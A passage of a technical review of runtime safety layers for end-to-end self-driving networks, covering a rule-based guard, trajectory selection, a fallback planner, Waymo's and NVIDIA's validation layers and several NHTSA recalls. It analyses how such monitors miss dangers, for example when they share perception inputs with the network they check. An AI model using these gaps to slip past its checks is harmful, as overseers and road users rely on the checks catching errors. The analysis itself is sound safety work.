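The upper limit on u is then (v_stop − v)/c, cut off at −1 and 1, where the constant c converts a speed difference into a pedal position. Suppose, with invented values, that d is 20 metres, a is 4 m/s² and c is 5 m/s. The safe speed, v_stop, is then 12.6 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s may use up to 53% of its throttle, while one travelling at 15 m/s must apply at least 47% of its braking power. If the network is unsure whether the light is red, the limit is less strict.

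This formula doesn't guarantee by itself that the car will stop in time, although the paper presents the guard's corrections as safe by construction. At 12.6 m/s the limit is zero, so the car may coast, but a car that brakes at 4 m/s² would have to start braking immediately. The guard requires braking only after the car exceeds the safe speed. Stopping in time then depends on the buffer and on how much harder the car can brake than the formula assumes.

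### The nearest command, and what happens when rules clash

Once every rule has set its limit, the guard solves a small optimization problem. With x₀ = (u₀, s₀) as the network's command, it finds

x* = argmin ½‖x − x₀‖² over all x that satisfy every active rule.

This is projection, the method that Krasowski and colleagues compared with masking and replacement. It is simple here because each rule limits only one of the two numbers. The guard can lower u₀ to the smallest of the four limits and cut s₀ back to the steering limit. Suppose the network outputs u = 0.6 and s = 0.5. If the speed rule allows u up to 0.2, the red-light rule requires −0.5 or less, and the steering rule allows turns of up to 0.3, the car receives u = −0.5 and s = 0.3.

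The rules can't contradict each other mathematically, because all four limits on u are upper limits. Any u that meets the lowest limit meets the others, and full braking always satisfies every rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids conflicting duties in the same way.

But sometimes braking is the wrong response. The guard can't make a car accelerate out of a junction, and it can't steer around an obstacle unless the network planned to. In one test, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard stopped the car, which then ran out of time. A timeout counts as a better result than a collision in the benchmark, but on a real road a car stopped halfway into the oncoming lane is a hazard.

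### When the scene data are wrong

The guard relies entirely on perception data. Its strongest protection against errors in that data is the radar, which detects solid objects without having to classify them. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, and the guard braked. The guard also stores recent detections for a short time, so it still takes account of an obstacle that briefly disappears from the data.

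The red-light rule has no such second source. It takes the state of the light from the network's overhead map or, failing that, from the network's object detector. If the network misses the light in both, neither the network nor the guard will respond, which is a common-cause failure. The planned path is another weak point because the guard ignores obstacles outside the corridor, and the corridor comes from the network the guard is supposed to check.

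The experiments compare TFv6 with and without the guard but don't change the perception software, so they don't show how often wrong scene data would let a dangerous command past the guard.

### Fewer crashes, more waiting

The main test was Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts while the other changes their appearance or arrangement. Each version drove every route three times.

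The driving score in the table measures progress along the route, with a penalty for each infraction. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completed without an infraction. The paper does not report route completion separately.

| Routes | Measure | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Familiar | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
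| Unfamiliar | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Unfamiliar | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The success rate on unfamiliar routes rose by 10.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 15% relative improvement. The guarded network had the highest harmonic mean of the two scores among learned drivers on the public leaderboard, with 80.6 against 78.3 for the next best, BridgeDrive. A rule-based driver with perfect information from the simulator scored higher still, at 94.6.

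| Share of routes with | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The headline "up to 53%" reduction in collisions is for pedestrians, and the evidence for vehicles is much weaker. If the percentages refer to the 300 runs on unfamiliar routes, as seems likely, collisions with vehicles fell from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Since the guard can only slow the car down, the paper argues that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a crash as different kinds of outcome rather than as penalties of different sizes. That seems right, though a score that ignored delay would favour a car that never moves.

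On a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, the guard lowered TFv6's success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many routes failed. The extra failures came from false alarms in situations that the network already handled well.

The scores for TFv6 alone come from the public leaderboard, while the guarded version ran on the researchers' own computers, so differences between the set-ups may account for part of the change. There are also no ablations, which would switch off one rule at a time, so the effect of each rule is unknown. The collision rule may account for almost all of the benefit, or the pedestrian rule may cause most of the delays.

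### Choosing among eight trajectories

When a network proposes several trajectories, choosing a better one is another way to reduce risk. *AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) does this for Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter driving model. The model takes in camera images and a text prompt, writes out its reasoning and produces trajectories. In the experiments, it sampled eight trajectories per decision. The standard software executes the first one.

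AlpaSafe adds a small network that estimates each candidate's collision risk and off-road risk and scores how well the drive should go. It drops a candidate if another is at least as good on both risks and better on one. About two candidates remain on average, and AlpaSafe picks the one with the highest score.

For example, suppose A has a collision risk of 2 and an off-road risk of 5, B has 3 and 6, and C has 4 and 1. AlpaSafe drops B because A is lower on both risks. It then chooses between A and C by score, so it may pick C even though A is less likely to hit something.

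This resembles the ranking of actions that a learner can submit to a post-posed shield, but that shield executes only actions it has verified as safe. AlpaSafe has no threshold for acceptable risk and no fallback, so if all eight trajectories lead to a crash, the car still follows one. Wang and colleagues state that their filter compares predicted risks and gives no absolute guarantee.

They tested the choices on 525 scenes in AlpaSim, a driving simulator that had already simulated the outcome of every candidate trajectory. The next table shows how often the chosen trajectory ended in an at-fault collision or off the road.

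| Choice | Collision or off-road |
|---|---|
| First candidate (default) | 6.41% |
| Random candidate | 6.10% |
| AlpaSafe without information about the scene | about 5.65% |
| AlpaSafe | 4.93% |

The third row shows a version that received only the shapes of the trajectories. It achieved about half of AlpaSafe's improvement over the default, which suggests that some trajectories are recognisably bad on almost any road. The rest came from a single vector that Alpamayo-1.5 already computes when it processes the scene. Because AlpaSafe reuses this vector, choosing a trajectory takes only 0.75 milliseconds, while simulating even one candidate takes nearly two minutes.

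The results are preliminary because Wang and colleagues settled on the selection rule after analysing outcomes from the same scenes. They also tested only single choices, whereas a car on the road chooses several times a second and each choice changes the situation for the next.

### Handing over to a second planner

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat et al., October 2026) proposes a third design, close to the Simplex architecture. An older end-to-end network, TransFuser++, normally drives. A supervising component calculates the risk at each point of the network's path, and if the highest value exceeds a threshold, a second planner takes over. This planner uses model predictive control, repeatedly computing the best movement over the next few seconds from a model of the car.

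The risk depends on traffic rules as well as distance. Each car, pedestrian or lane marking adds risk around itself, and written rules determine how much. For instance, if an ambulance is about to reach a junction, the self-driving car loses its right of way even at a green light, and the whole junction becomes risky.

The test consisted of 160 simulated scenarios at four junctions. In each one, another car or an ambulance ran a red light.

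| Collisions in 160 runs | TransFuser++ | With the second planner | TFv6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| With a tree or fence | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Janssen and colleagues report that collisions fell by 89%, but this figure includes only collisions between vehicles. The second planner caused seven new crashes when it swerved to avoid another vehicle and commanded more steering than the car could deliver. With these included, collisions fell by 75%, from 48 to 12. TFv6, a newer network with no supervisor, had eight collisions.

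The seven crashes show why a Simplex design needs a proof that its safe controller can keep the car safe from the moment it takes over. The supervisor also checks only the 12.5 metres of path that TransFuser++ predicts, which is less than the 14 metres the car needs to stop from its maximum speed of 15 m/s when braking at 8 m/s². It relied on perfect simulator data for some inputs, such as other vehicles' speeds, and ran slower than real time.

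### What Waymo has published

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best-known check of this kind in commercial use. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of its onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios points out that a high standard also helps Waymo commercially, because rivals with newer systems would have to meet it.

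Waymo describes the check publicly in two company posts. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that then verifies them. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an AI-based safety system that monitors every proposed trajectory and compares it with physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

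| Question | Answer in the two posts |
|---|---|
| Where does the layer run? | in the car, separately from the model that proposes trajectories |
| What does it check? | every proposed trajectory, for physical limits, traffic laws and collision risk |
| How does it work? | with AI, including techniques like reinforcement learning |
| Which rules and limits does it use? | not disclosed |
| What does the car do after a rejection? | not disclosed |
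| How often does it miss a danger or reject a safe trajectory? | not disclosed |
| Has Waymo proved any property of it? | not disclosed |

The layer sits where a post-posed shield would, but whether it offers a shield's guarantee depends on the unanswered questions, above all what it does after rejecting a trajectory. It can reject any trajectory safely if it has already checked a way to stop, as in the Munich method, but simply braking may cause another problem, as in Tsai and Hariri's tests.

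An "AI-based" validation layer also differs from the shields in the literature. Bloem and colleagues wanted a shield small enough to verify, and the research guard's five rules fit on a page. A learned checker can recognise dangers that are hard to put into a formula, but proving anything about such a checker is much harder. Waymo may well use learning to judge the situation and fixed limits to make the decision. The August post mentions both in the same sentence but doesn't explain how they fit together.

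It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to Waymo, one component, the World Decoder, predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the decoder could affect both a trajectory and its validation. The layer may have other inputs that would let it catch such an error, but neither post lists any.

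Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure is for the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and planner, and nothing published shows how much the validation layer contributes.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

DRIVE AV, NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end network for the core driving. NVIDIA says a rule-based "parallel classical safety stack", built on Halos, its safety system for autonomous vehicles, adds redundancy and guardrails. In a second account, NVIDIA extends the redundancy to sensing, planning and execution, which would mean the classical stack does much more than check the final trajectory.

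How the car decides between the two is less clear. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safer and more comfortable path, which is usually the network's. If that is accurate, the arrangement is closer to AlpaSafe's selection than to a shield, which would reject an unsafe path however comfortable it was. RoboHorizon is a small news site, so its report is weak evidence about how the software works.

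In June 2026, NVIDIA announced Halos Applications, a layer of deterministic, rule-based functions for robotaxis, including automatic emergency braking and collision warning. Carmakers can combine it with Alpamayo models. It is closer to the shield tradition than Waymo's AI-based layer, since fixed rules are easier to analyse. But emergency braking may start too late to prevent a crash, as Chow and colleagues noted. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" but doesn't specify their rules, fallback or error rates.

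### Recalls and investigations

US regulators publish records of errors by Waymo's cars, and several involve traffic laws that the company's validation layer is supposed to check. None of the recall reports discussed here mentions the layer. They show that the complete system let certain trajectories through, but not whether the layer lacked a rule, received wrong information or failed in some other way. They also leave out the cases where the layer worked, because a rejected trajectory leaves nothing to report.

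The longest-running problem concerns school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Topka, head of the defects office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to Waymo about a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin, Texas.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for recalling the software of 3,067 cars in December. A feature in the cars keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. After an update changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, it classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and those cars moved on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

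The software thus put a courtesy above a legal duty. A separate check that enforced the school-bus law should have rejected the trajectory if it had correct information about the bus. But these incidents happened before Waymo's December post, and the record doesn't show whether the affected software already included the validation layer.

Later, in January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). If the validation layer used the assistant's answer, it could have applied the law correctly and still let the car pass. If it checked the signals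 independently, it either failed to detect them or did not override the assistant.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

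A flood in April 2026 exposed a different weakness. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. No part of the system enforced a rule that would have made it stop. A more accurate sensor would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

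The same spring, Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. In Phoenix, they passed ramp closure signs without recognising them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars entered closed lanes in one day by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, gives two possible causes: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, as in the school-bus fault, another aim outweighed a rule that should have been absolute, which a shield as defined by Bloem and colleagues would not allow.

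Waymo updated its cars in June and returned to the freeways. After further incidents in construction zones, California barred its cars from freeways in November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the country. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. To check a trajectory against the law in that situation, a validation layer would have to store the officer's presence and last signal, much as the traffic-light shield has to store which road last had green.
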